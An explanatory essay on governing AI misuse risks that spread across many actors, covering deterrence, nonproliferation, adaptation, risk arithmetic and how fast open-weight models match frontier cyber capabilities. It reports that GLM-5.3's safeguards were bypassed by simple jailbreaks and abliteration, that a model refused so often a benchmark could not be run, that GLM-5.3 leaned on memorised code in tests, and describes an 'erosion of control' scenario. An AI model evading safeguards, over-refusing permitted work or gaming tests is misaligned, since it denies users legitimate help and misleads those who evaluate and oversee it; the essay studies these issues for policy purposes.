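# Governing AI risks that spread across many actors

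## How the problem changes when many actors hold a dangerous capability

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and institutions that governments, companies and other bodies use to try to limit harm from AI. Some of that harm could come from one identifiable opponent, such as a rival state with an AI-designed weapon. Other harm is diffuse, meaning that many actors contribute to it and it would still occur if any one of them stopped. Online fraud is already diffuse in this way, so arresting any one fraudster barely reduces the total amount of fraud.

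A dangerous capability becomes a diffuse risk as it spreads to more users, a process called diffusion. With AI this can happen fast, because companies sell the public cheap access to strong models and some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall these models once they are published. Policymakers can try to keep the capability from reaching more actors, which is called nonproliferation, or they can accept that it will spread and change society so that it does less harm, which is called adaptation. Work on adaptation draws on public health, ecology and disaster planning as well as security studies.

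### What deterrence requires

Security policy developed mostly around a single-adversary frame, which treats a risk as the plan of one identifiable opponent who can be deterred, denied or stopped. In Schaub's (2009) account of deterrence in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, an adversary compares the expected value of complying with that of defying, and the deterrer succeeds by making defiance worth less than compliance. The deterrer can threaten punishment, which increases the expected harm from defiance, or denial, which lowers the expected benefit by making the attack unlikely to achieve much.

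*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written for Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that deterrence relies on an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour, and that an aggressor will hold back only if it thinks its victim might trace the attack. No nuclear attacker could expect to stay anonymous, because satellites detect launches and forensic work identifies nuclear material. The paper raises the concern that AI will produce weapons that lack this traceability, such as sophisticated cyberattacks, or biological agents that take a long time to show their effects.

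In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this frame to AI. They foresee "mutual assured AI malfunction" between great powers, a standoff in which each state refrains from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the project. They propose nonproliferation against terrorists and small pariah states, with governments tracking high-end chips, developers guarding their model weights, and companies detecting and blocking malicious use. Even the measures against terrorists depend on having few actors to govern, because they act on chipmakers and leading developers, who are few although the terrorists may be many.

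As more actors gain a dangerous capability, attacks soon become harder to attribute. If only three governments could have built a weapon, its use narrows the suspects to three, but the choice of weapon gives almost no clue when a million people have the means. States can also conceal their role among the many possible suspects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes governments working through proxies, contractors and commercially available tools so that they can deny involvement, and concludes that threat analysis cannot assume "a small number of rational, unitary state adversaries".

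As the number of offenders grows, limited enforcement capacity makes each one less likely to be punished. Suppose prosecutors can bring 100 cases a year. With 200 offenders, each has a one in two chance of being prosecuted. With 10,000, the chance is one in a hundred, and the lower risk tempts more people to offend. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, showed that such a system can settle at either a high or a low rate of violation. If potential offenders are deterrable enough, raising the probability of punishment for each violation can move the system to the low rate, and the authorities end up punishing fewer people than before. Large numbers therefore do not defeat deterrence by themselves. A low rate counts as success in policing fraud, but it is much less reassuring for engineered pandemics, because even a low rate might mean that one occurs.

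Restricting access to the tool also fails because the restriction is only as strong as the most permissive supplier. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, Kyle Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users look for the country whose systems have the fewest restrictions. Michael O'Hanlon adds that laboratories and computers lack the large physical footprint that made older arms control workable. Generous and colleagues say they have found no satisfactory answer to this "extreme democratization", since guardrails are brittle, open models are close behind the leading ones, and no country controls what others release. In November 2025 they saw no sign yet that AI let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival, but they suspected that this was due to the state of the technology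 at the time rather than a deeper limit.

Denial in Schaub's sense, the kind that makes an attack fail, still works as the number of actors grows. A patched program resists an intruder whether or not anyone knows who the intruder is.

### Misuse, interaction and accumulation

Diffuse risks differ in how much intent they contain, and so in how much of the older toolkit still works on them.

Misuse by many people is the form of the problem closest to ordinary crime. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, is the usual example. Chan describes AI tools that impersonate a victim's co-workers and automatically tailor messages to large numbers of targets. Every sender means harm and breaks the law, so authorities have some legal means of acting against each of them. But the senders need no common leader or plan, and arresting one leaves the others with the same tool.

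AI agents, systems that act through tools over many steps with limited human direction, can cause harm through their interactions even when nobody intends it. The Federation of American Scientists points to automated trading, where programs that each behave as their owners intended can together produce rapid swings in the market. It explains the danger with "normal accident theory", which comes from the study of hazardous industries. According to the theory, accidents are inherent in systems whose components interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads faster than operators can diagnose it.

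*Position*, a paper by Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), defines "diffusion effects" as "the aggregate effects of widespread deployment of and interactions between AI models and systems". The paper is about "non-model gains", which are improvements in what AI can do that do not come from a better base model. Its examples of diffusion effects are cascading failures and monoculture, in which many users depend on the same model, so one flaw reaches all of them. Goemans and colleagues argue that wide deployment can create a collective capability that nobody could predict from the model alone. Even careful testing of the model before release would therefore miss it. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they list these effects among limits that may become prominent later.

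The evidence on interacting agents is still mostly expert opinion and scenario work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, includes differing comments on the subject. One respondent suspected that people would lose track of millions of autonomous agents. Another comment described multi-agent problems more as a catalyst for other risks than as a separate risk. Another view was that proper controls on deployed systems could handle agents that coordinate cyberattacks. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), which builds its taxonomy from exploratory scenarios, describes research on the subject as just beginning. It also distinguishes systemic risks that end in sudden catastrophe from those that wear society down slowly.

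In accumulation, many small harms slowly add up to a total that no one intended. Although Hendrycks and colleagues pay much attention to rival states and terrorists, they also describe a case of accumulation under the heading "erosion of control". A firm lets AI handle its correspondence, then its projects, then whole departments. Competitors who hold back fall behind, so they follow. The pace of business rises until only more AI can keep up, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and eventually switching the systems off would mean losses no one will accept. No firm does anything unlawful or even foolish. Deterrence doesn't work here because there is no forbidden act to punish. Hendrycks and colleagues argue from incentives rather than measurements, and how far firms would really go is an open question.

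### From a model's development to its damage

Those governing such risks need points at which to intervene that do not depend on finding a culprit. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) identifies them along a causal chain with five links. Someone develops an AI capability, it diffuses to various users, and someone uses it in a way that could cause harm. That use leads to an initial harm, which is the first damaging event, and then to further damage, which the paper calls the impact and which might be measured in lives, money or national security.

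Their running example is spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at particular people. A developer builds a general-purpose model that writes well, and the model becomes widely available. A cybercriminal uses it to automate messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when a message works and the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact comes later, when he sells what he found to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

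Measures at the first two links are capability-modifying interventions. At the development stage, the company could train the model to refuse requests for such messages, or decline to build certain capabilities in the first place. At the diffusion stage it could release the model in steps, offer it only through its own servers, and cut off customers who break the terms of use. The remaining three links belong to adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues define as a reduction in the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability:

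- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The manufacturer can keep the names and contact details of its staff out of easy reach, and the state can threaten credible punishment.
- Defence accepts that the messages will arrive and makes them less likely to succeed. Staff learn to recognise them, software flags the suspicious ones, and only a few employees can open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
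- Remedy accepts that the criminal got in and limits what follows. False and misleading documents on the server spoil the value of the stolen set. The government can also reduce the incentives for engineers to go and work for the buyer, since written plans often need an expert's unwritten knowledge.

A measure's category depends on where it has its effect, regardless of when it happens. Punishment comes after a crime but counts as avoidance, because its main use is to deter the next offender. The false documents are on the server before the break-in but count as remedy.

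Bernardi and colleagues argue that the first two links become less reliable over time, though they do not want to abandon them. More organisations become able to train a given capability, some of them release it without safeguards, and small teams can strip the safeguards from open weights at little expense. Secrecy can also fail, as it did when Meta's Llama model leaked a week after the company offered it to researchers on request. Restrictions affect legitimate users too, since preventing a model from discussing virology hinders medical students as well as would-be bioterrorists.

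Hendrycks and colleagues give the strongest reason for doubting that adaptation can provide enough protection. Cures take longer to make than pathogens, and power grids or water systems may run unpatched software for years because operators cannot interrupt the service or the supplier has gone out of business. They argue that attackers have the advantage in these fields, so access must stay restricted. The adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's appearance in the leading models and its wide availability, also limits how much adaptation can be ready before the harm arrives.

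The chain fits misuse best because it starts with a tool and passes through a user. Bernardi and colleagues extend it to the gradual handover of decisions to AI, treating growing reliance on AI as the use and high-stakes decisions without effective human oversight as the initial harm. Avoidance then means legal limits on automation in certain roles, defence means audits and human sign-off, and remedy means the power to remove an AI decision-maker that does damage. The chain fits interacting agents less well because one agent's output is another's input. This creates a loop, so which event counts as the initial one is partly a matter of choice.

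### The arithmetic of many actors

A short calculation shows why the number of actors matters so much. Let each of N actors have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one particular actor causes none is 1 − p, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, and so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses this formula to model civilisational survival. Sotos estimated that about two actors could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. If each had a 1% chance per year of doing so, the yearly risk would be about 2%. Deterring one of them with complete reliability would halve that risk, and the single-adversary frame was made for this situation.

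If a million people hold the capability and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the risk of at least one catastrophe is about 63% a year. Stopping one person lowers that risk by less than one in a million. Halving the number of holders would be an extraordinary feat of nonproliferation, but it would still leave a risk of about 39%. A measure that makes each attempt 90% less likely to succeed would lower the risk from 63% to about 10%.

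If N actors hold a dangerous capability, and each has a small probability p of causing harm with it, the chance that at least one does depends only on the product of N and p. A tenfold cut in either therefore has the same effect. Control of diffusion lowers N. Avoidance and defence lower p, avoidance by making a given person less likely to try and defence by making an attempt less likely to succeed. Remedy doesn't change the probability but reduces the damage per event. There may be little left to remedy if small groups have the power to ruin everybody, the case that the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored as the "vulnerable world".

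In the same model, the median time to the first catastrophe is roughly 0.7/(N × p). *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) gives civilisation a median of 231 years if 3,000 molecular biologists know how to collapse it and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so. With 30,000 such biologists, the median falls to 23 years. An earlier paper by Sotos estimates that a median of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of people with the capability grows by 1% a year.

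None of this is a forecast. Nobody has measured p, and Sotos chose one in a million as an illustration and said it was probably too low. His estimate of N is also rough, because he counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years, which is very different from counting people who could make and release a weapon.

The formula also depends on attackers acting independently, but real attackers share tools and news. Suppose a working method leaks in one year out of ten, every holder's chance of causing a catastrophe rises to one in 100,000 in that year, and nothing happens in the other nine. The long-run average is still one catastrophe a year, but the chance of at least one in any given year drops from 63% to 10%, and the bad year brings about ten. An emergency service that had planned for about one a year would have serious difficulty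 responding to that many.

The other assumption, that all actors are equally dangerous, matters more for policy. Sotos shows that an actor three times as dangerous as the rest counts as three actors, provided that no one's yearly probability exceeds about 0.1. By that rule, a hostile machine with a 5% chance per year counts as 50,000 of his biologists. He concluded that a first superintelligence might add little to the danger in a world already full of capable humans. The rule also matters for allocating police or intelligence work, because stopping one such actor reduces risk as much as stopping 50,000 ordinary ones.

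Suppose that 90 of the million people each have a 1% chance per year, while everyone else has a one-in-ten-million chance. Those 90 people account for nine-tenths of the risk, and the total risk is almost the same as before.

| Measure | Everyone equally dangerous | 90 people carry nine-tenths of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 63% |
| Stop 90 people: any 90, or the dangerous 90 | 63% | 10% |
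| Remove half of all holders at random | 39% | 39% |
| Make every attempt 90% less likely to succeed | 10% | 10% |

When the danger is concentrated in 90 people, finding them achieves as much as hardening a whole society, and the single-adversary frame becomes useful again. Sotos also considers the extreme case, in which one person acquires the capability precisely in order to use it. If that person is certain to succeed and everyone else in a population of one million is harmless, the average danger per person is still one in a million, but the overall risk is 100%, and arresting that person would remove it.

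All of this assumes that the authorities can identify the 90 in time. If they cannot, they must rely on measures that cover everyone, and the last row of the table may overstate how well these work, because determined attackers are the most likely to get around a general defence. If the defences stop 90% of ordinary attempts but none of those by the 90, the yearly risk falls only from 63% to 60%.

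## Measuring how far a capability has spread and how long there is to prepare

A government protecting people from a dangerous capability needs to know how many people can use it now, and how long before many more can. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes this period, the adaptation buffer, as the gap between frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and "proliferated models", which anyone can obtain. During the buffer, defenders know what malicious users will soon be able to do and still have time to prepare.

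The buffer closes because a given level of performance gets cheaper to match once somebody has reached it. Training the best model costs more every year, but matching last year's best costs far less than the original did. Hacking a power grid or making smallpox requires a fixed level of capability, so restricting access to that capability gets harder as costs fall. According to Toner, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

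She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can hold back open equivalents of the leading models, so that the buffer ends later. Researchers can also make it start earlier by forecasting a dangerous capability before it arrives, because defenders can start work as soon as they have a credible forecast.

To estimate a buffer, researchers need the date when leading models first show the capability and the date when open-weight models match it. The amount of harm also depends on what the open model costs to run, whether its safeguards still work after release and how much it helps a real user.

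### When open-weight models catch up

The best-documented recent case is in cybersecurity. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner never allowed. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

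*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests of the model. One test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). On this test, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos Preview between four and five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in warning about open weights, so other testers' figures matter.

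Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, averages the lag over many models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It then found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open-weight model. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

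These figures depend on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, so a model that is probably still somewhat worse can pass. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only cyber capabilities. It compares Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 with older closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's servers. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks. The main one has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human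 expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has fewer of these long tests and treats them as weaker evidence. In 2025 it measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed on its tests.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, reached a similar figure for cyber. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model equal to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but only to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on general capability. Estimates for GLM-5.3 differ more. CAISI's parent agency puts it around four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) used Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks and found a longer lag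 for the same model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an overview of its findings, also includes a lag for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

| Capability | Open-weight model | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best at each date, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| General | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 6 months |
| Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4 months |
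| Cyber, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | AISI | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber, overall | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 4 months |
| Cyber, overall | GLM-5.3 | The Straits Times, citing the US agency | About 4 months |
| Cyber, overall | GLM-5.3 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | Several | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

All of these lags are months rather than years, but it's less clear which domain has the longer lag. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber than in general, while Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind on cyber. A difference of two or three months between domains may therefore reflect the choice of tests.

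### What the model costs to run

Anyone can download GLM-5.2 for free, but running it takes powerful hardware. CAISI ran it on data-centre chips in the cloud. Most people would rent such chips or pay a company that hosts the model.

AISI estimated the cost of its simulated attacks from the developers' advertised prices. A run of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. V4-Pro got less far into the network than the Claude models, but it was also cheaper on tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, costing $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

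Real exploits can be cheap too. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. Kumari reports that the model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. Almost any serious attacker, such as a criminal group, could afford that.

The capability takes longer to reach hardware that people own than hardware they rent. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. The later date matters to governments because a hosting company can monitor its customers and cut them off, whereas nobody monitors a model on a private machine. The buffer can therefore end several months later for private use than for rented access.

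### Whether safeguards survive release

GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2's capability on these cyber and biology tasks only a few months behind that of the leading closed models.

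In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that had an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. It refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that had no stated malicious purpose, so a user can get the help by leaving out the reason for the request. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese ones.

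Newer open-weight models still have weak safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. When the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it helped with exploits and other offensive operations without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

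Users can also strip the safeguards from open weights, as Bernardi and colleagues warned. AISI adds that monitoring, filters and user bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals through abliteration, which alters the weights to suppress them, and the altered copy still performed most of its normal tasks. Safeguards in an open model therefore add almost nothing to the buffer against a competent user, though they may stop a casual one.

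### How much the model helps a real user

Access to a capable model does not make its user capable. AISI's simulated attacks involved no human attacker, and Anthropic's experiments used professional researchers, who could recognise a promising result and correct a bad one. Neither set of tests shows how much a novice would gain from a model. The gap between access and ability is probably wider in biology, where someone has to handle cells and equipment by hand.

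In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and co-authors gave 153 novices tasks in a physical laboratory, some with AI assistance and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without. The two groups were roughly equal in size, so this is about four people against five, far too few to show a difference either way.

The researchers also estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a single task. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The uncertainty grows over a series of tasks. If someone must complete three tasks, and AI changes the chance of success on each by the same factor, independently of the others, then the interval implies that AI could multiply the chance of completing all three by anything from 0.4 to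 18.

The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't show how much a 2026 model would help. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5 (August 2025), a difference as large as the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. A stronger model might help novices much more, or their lack of practical skill might still hold them back. Only another trial could settle this, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable one with newer models yet.

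Toner had argued earlier that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help of this kind. The trial doesn't refute her, because she says the buffer begins once there is a clear forecast, even without proof that novices succeed.

People who are able to attack may never do so. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how the spread of a capability could lead to an attack. In a pre-mortem, analysts suppose that a failure has happened and work backwards to its causes. The paper looks for specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to such an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about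 how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur.

Because the predictions were made in advance, investigators could compare them with the facts after an attack, instead of fitting an explanation to the event. But the predictions concern how an attack would happen, so several years without one would neither confirm nor refute them. Those years would also provide little evidence about whether the spread of AI had made an attack more likely.

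### Subtracting the time a defence needs

A buffer is long enough only in relation to a particular defence. Let L be the lag between leading and open-weight models, D the time the defence takes to put in place, and W the warning, meaning how long before the capability first appears the defenders start work. If they start afterwards, W is negative. The time to spare is

margin = W + L − D.

A negative margin means that the capability becomes widely available before the defence is ready.

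The lag for exploit building starts in April 2026, with Mythos Preview. If defenders began work that month, W is zero. A lag of four months puts wide availability in August, about when GLM-5.3 arrived, and a lag of seven months would have put it in November.

One defence is to fix flaws in a browser and wait until most users have installed the fixes. Mozilla normally keeps detailed Firefox bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Three months is a reasonable guess for how long this defence takes. The other times in the table are also assumptions: six months to train utility staff and change their security practices, and two years to replace old control systems that operators cannot easily repair.

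| Defence | Time needed | Margin with a 4-month lag | Margin with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser repairs reach slow updaters | 3 months | +1 month | +4 months |
| Utilities train staff and change practices | 6 months | −2 months | +1 month |
| Utilities replace old control systems | 24 months | −20 months | −17 months |

Under any plausible estimate of the lag, replacing old control systems would take too long. That work has to begin well before any model shows the capability, or other measures have to protect those systems in the meantime. With a four-month lag, the training programme finishes in October, two months late, but defenders who had acted on a forecast in February would have finished on time. Starting a month late reduces the margin as much as a lag one month shorter. If the browser maker waited three months before starting, it would finish two months late instead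 of one month early. Z.ai's two-week delay added half a month to every margin.

The answer changes again if the lag differs by domain. For a defence that takes six months, CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 give a margin of about zero for general capabilities and −2 months for cyber. Epoch AI's figures nearly reverse this, with −2 months for general capabilities on its main rule and between zero and +1 for cyber. Someone planning defences against biological attack can't rely on either set of figures, because AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests, and medical countermeasures may take far longer to prepare than a software repair.

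Once a capability has spread, defenders can also have to race attackers each time somebody discovers a flaw. Publishing a repair can reveal the flaw it fixes, and attackers can exploit that flaw on every machine that has not yet installed the repair. Security researchers call the time between a repair's release and its installation the patch gap. Turning a repair into an exploit used to require scarce experts. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview did so by itself for 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs. It also built 8 complete exploits from 21 repairs to the core of Windows without the source code.

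GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, can also do some of this. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The lag between leading and open models therefore no longer protects users from this kind of attack. Their protection depends on whether the update or the exploit is ready first. If a model needs one day to build an exploit and the update reaches users two weeks after the repair becomes public, the margin is −13 days, meaning the exploit is ready 13 days before the update. Keeping the bug report private helps little when the published repair reveals the flaw.

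### Where the measurements go wrong

Open-weight models often look closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than they are in use. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the leading models on public mathematics tests. It trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and by 19 points on CAISI's own private programming test, which no developer could have trained on. *How far behind are open models* makes a broader comparison of public and private benchmarks and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as it appears on public ones. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag, the true lag would be nearly eight months, and a defence that takes six months to prepare would be ready with almost two months to spare.

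Tests can mislead when a model has memorised the code it is tested on. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model's answer drew partly on code reproduced from memory, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Remembering the original code makes a planted change easier to spot, but wouldn't help a model find a flaw that was always there. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorisation inflates scores for both open and closed models, and its effect on the lag between them is uncertain.

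A model can also do well on a test of one skill but poorly on longer tasks. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but it completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multistage attacks. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical.

Some testing errors make open models look less capable than they are. A company that hosts a model may run it badly, and a tester who relies on that company will attribute the poor results to the model. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. These errors make the buffer look longer than it is, which is more dangerous than making it look shorter because people may start preparing too late.

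Testing only the original version of a model can also understate how easily people could misuse it, because attackers can use modified copies, including ones that others have already stripped of refusals and posted online. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than through a hosted service, but it left the built-in refusals in place and tested no modified versions. It therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

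Nobody can measure the lag for a capability that nobody has tested. Z.ai published no cyber or safeguard results for GLM-5.2, so outsiders had to produce them after the weights were public. CAISI's biology test recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Toner also says someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The capability would then appear in leading and open models at once, so L would be zero. With no warning, the margin would be −D, and society would be exposed for as long as the defence took to build.

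## Choosing between restricting access, targeting dangerous actors and protecting everyone

When a capability will spread before the defences against it are ready, a government has three broad options. It can restrict access to the capability, target the people most likely to misuse it, or protect everyone by making attacks less likely to succeed and less damaging when they do. Most governments will do some of each, but their money and legal authority are limited, and the conditions that favour one option often weaken the case for another.

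### Restricting access

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the offence-defence balance when deciding whether to restrict a technology, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. They would let a technology spread freely if defenders gain more. They consider restrictions debatable if attackers gain more but can do only local damage. They would limit access if attackers gain more and the harm could grow into a catastrophe, and they include AI that can engineer weapons of mass destruction in this group.

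Hendrycks and colleagues begin their case with how little influence anyone has over terrorists. Rival states can deter each other with threats, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do. The researchers point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Despite its limited expertise, the cult killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. The researchers argue that a similar group could do far more damage with an AI system that explained how to design a pathogen, find the materials and spread it.

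Their proposed controls cover chips, model weights and customers. Anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence naming the recipient, and the chips could report their location and stop working in the wrong country. Developers would protect their weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but not against the most capable states, because that could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. Countries would agree to ban the release of open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist. Companies would check their customers' identities, so a working virologist could get help that an anonymous new account could not. None of these controls has to be perfect, because each should catch some of what the others miss.

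Filters, customer checks and bans work only on the developer's own servers, so they do not restrict a model once its weights are published. Hendrycks and colleagues call such weights "irreversibly proliferated". In July 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model in a crisis. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, notes that an open-weight model cannot have such a switch and that the bill in effect exempts these models. He argues that no law can allow people to publish any open model they like and also deal with catastrophic risks. His argument holds for laws that act only on developers, but a law could still reduce the harm by protecting potential targets.

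Toner objects that controls on a fixed capability have to keep tightening as its cost falls. She imagines a world where building a bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors begin with enrichment plants, but eventually they have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls become both more intrusive and less effective. She thinks chip controls could limit who assembles the huge clusters that train leading models, but are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

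Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent the spread of these capabilities indefinitely. In the April 2025 version of their paper, however, they say that nonproliferation gives policymakers time to make society more resilient but is not a permanent solution to malicious use. Toner also supports keeping new capabilities private for a while. They therefore agree on some delay, and disagree mainly about how long it can last and how much intrusion it justifies.

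A delay is most useful when it allows enough time to prepare a particular defence. With a four-month lag, two extra months would let utilities finish training their staff. Replacing old control systems would take 20 extra months, during which every capable developer in every country would have to hold back. Short delays are also easier to accept politically. Dean Ball writes in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said companies could not offer models like Claude Mythos Preview to the public as soon as they were ready.

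### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think restriction gets too much attention. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They warn that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

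In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson praised their essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* and agreed that the economic evidence so far fitted its argument, but he asked what would follow if the argument was wrong. He was more worried about safety than about jobs. AI develops abilities that its developers do not foresee, and he thought this could justify "extraordinary" rules to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous.

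Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their best-known economic argument is that AI changes the economy slowly because firms have to build products and reorganise their work. They concede that this offers no reassurance about misuse, since an attacker can skip those steps. Their case on misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance and on how well society prepares.

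They judge how extraordinary a government measure is by how far it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation was extraordinary in all these ways, and it required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, so enforcement would have to expand to licensing new models and limiting what people can publish.

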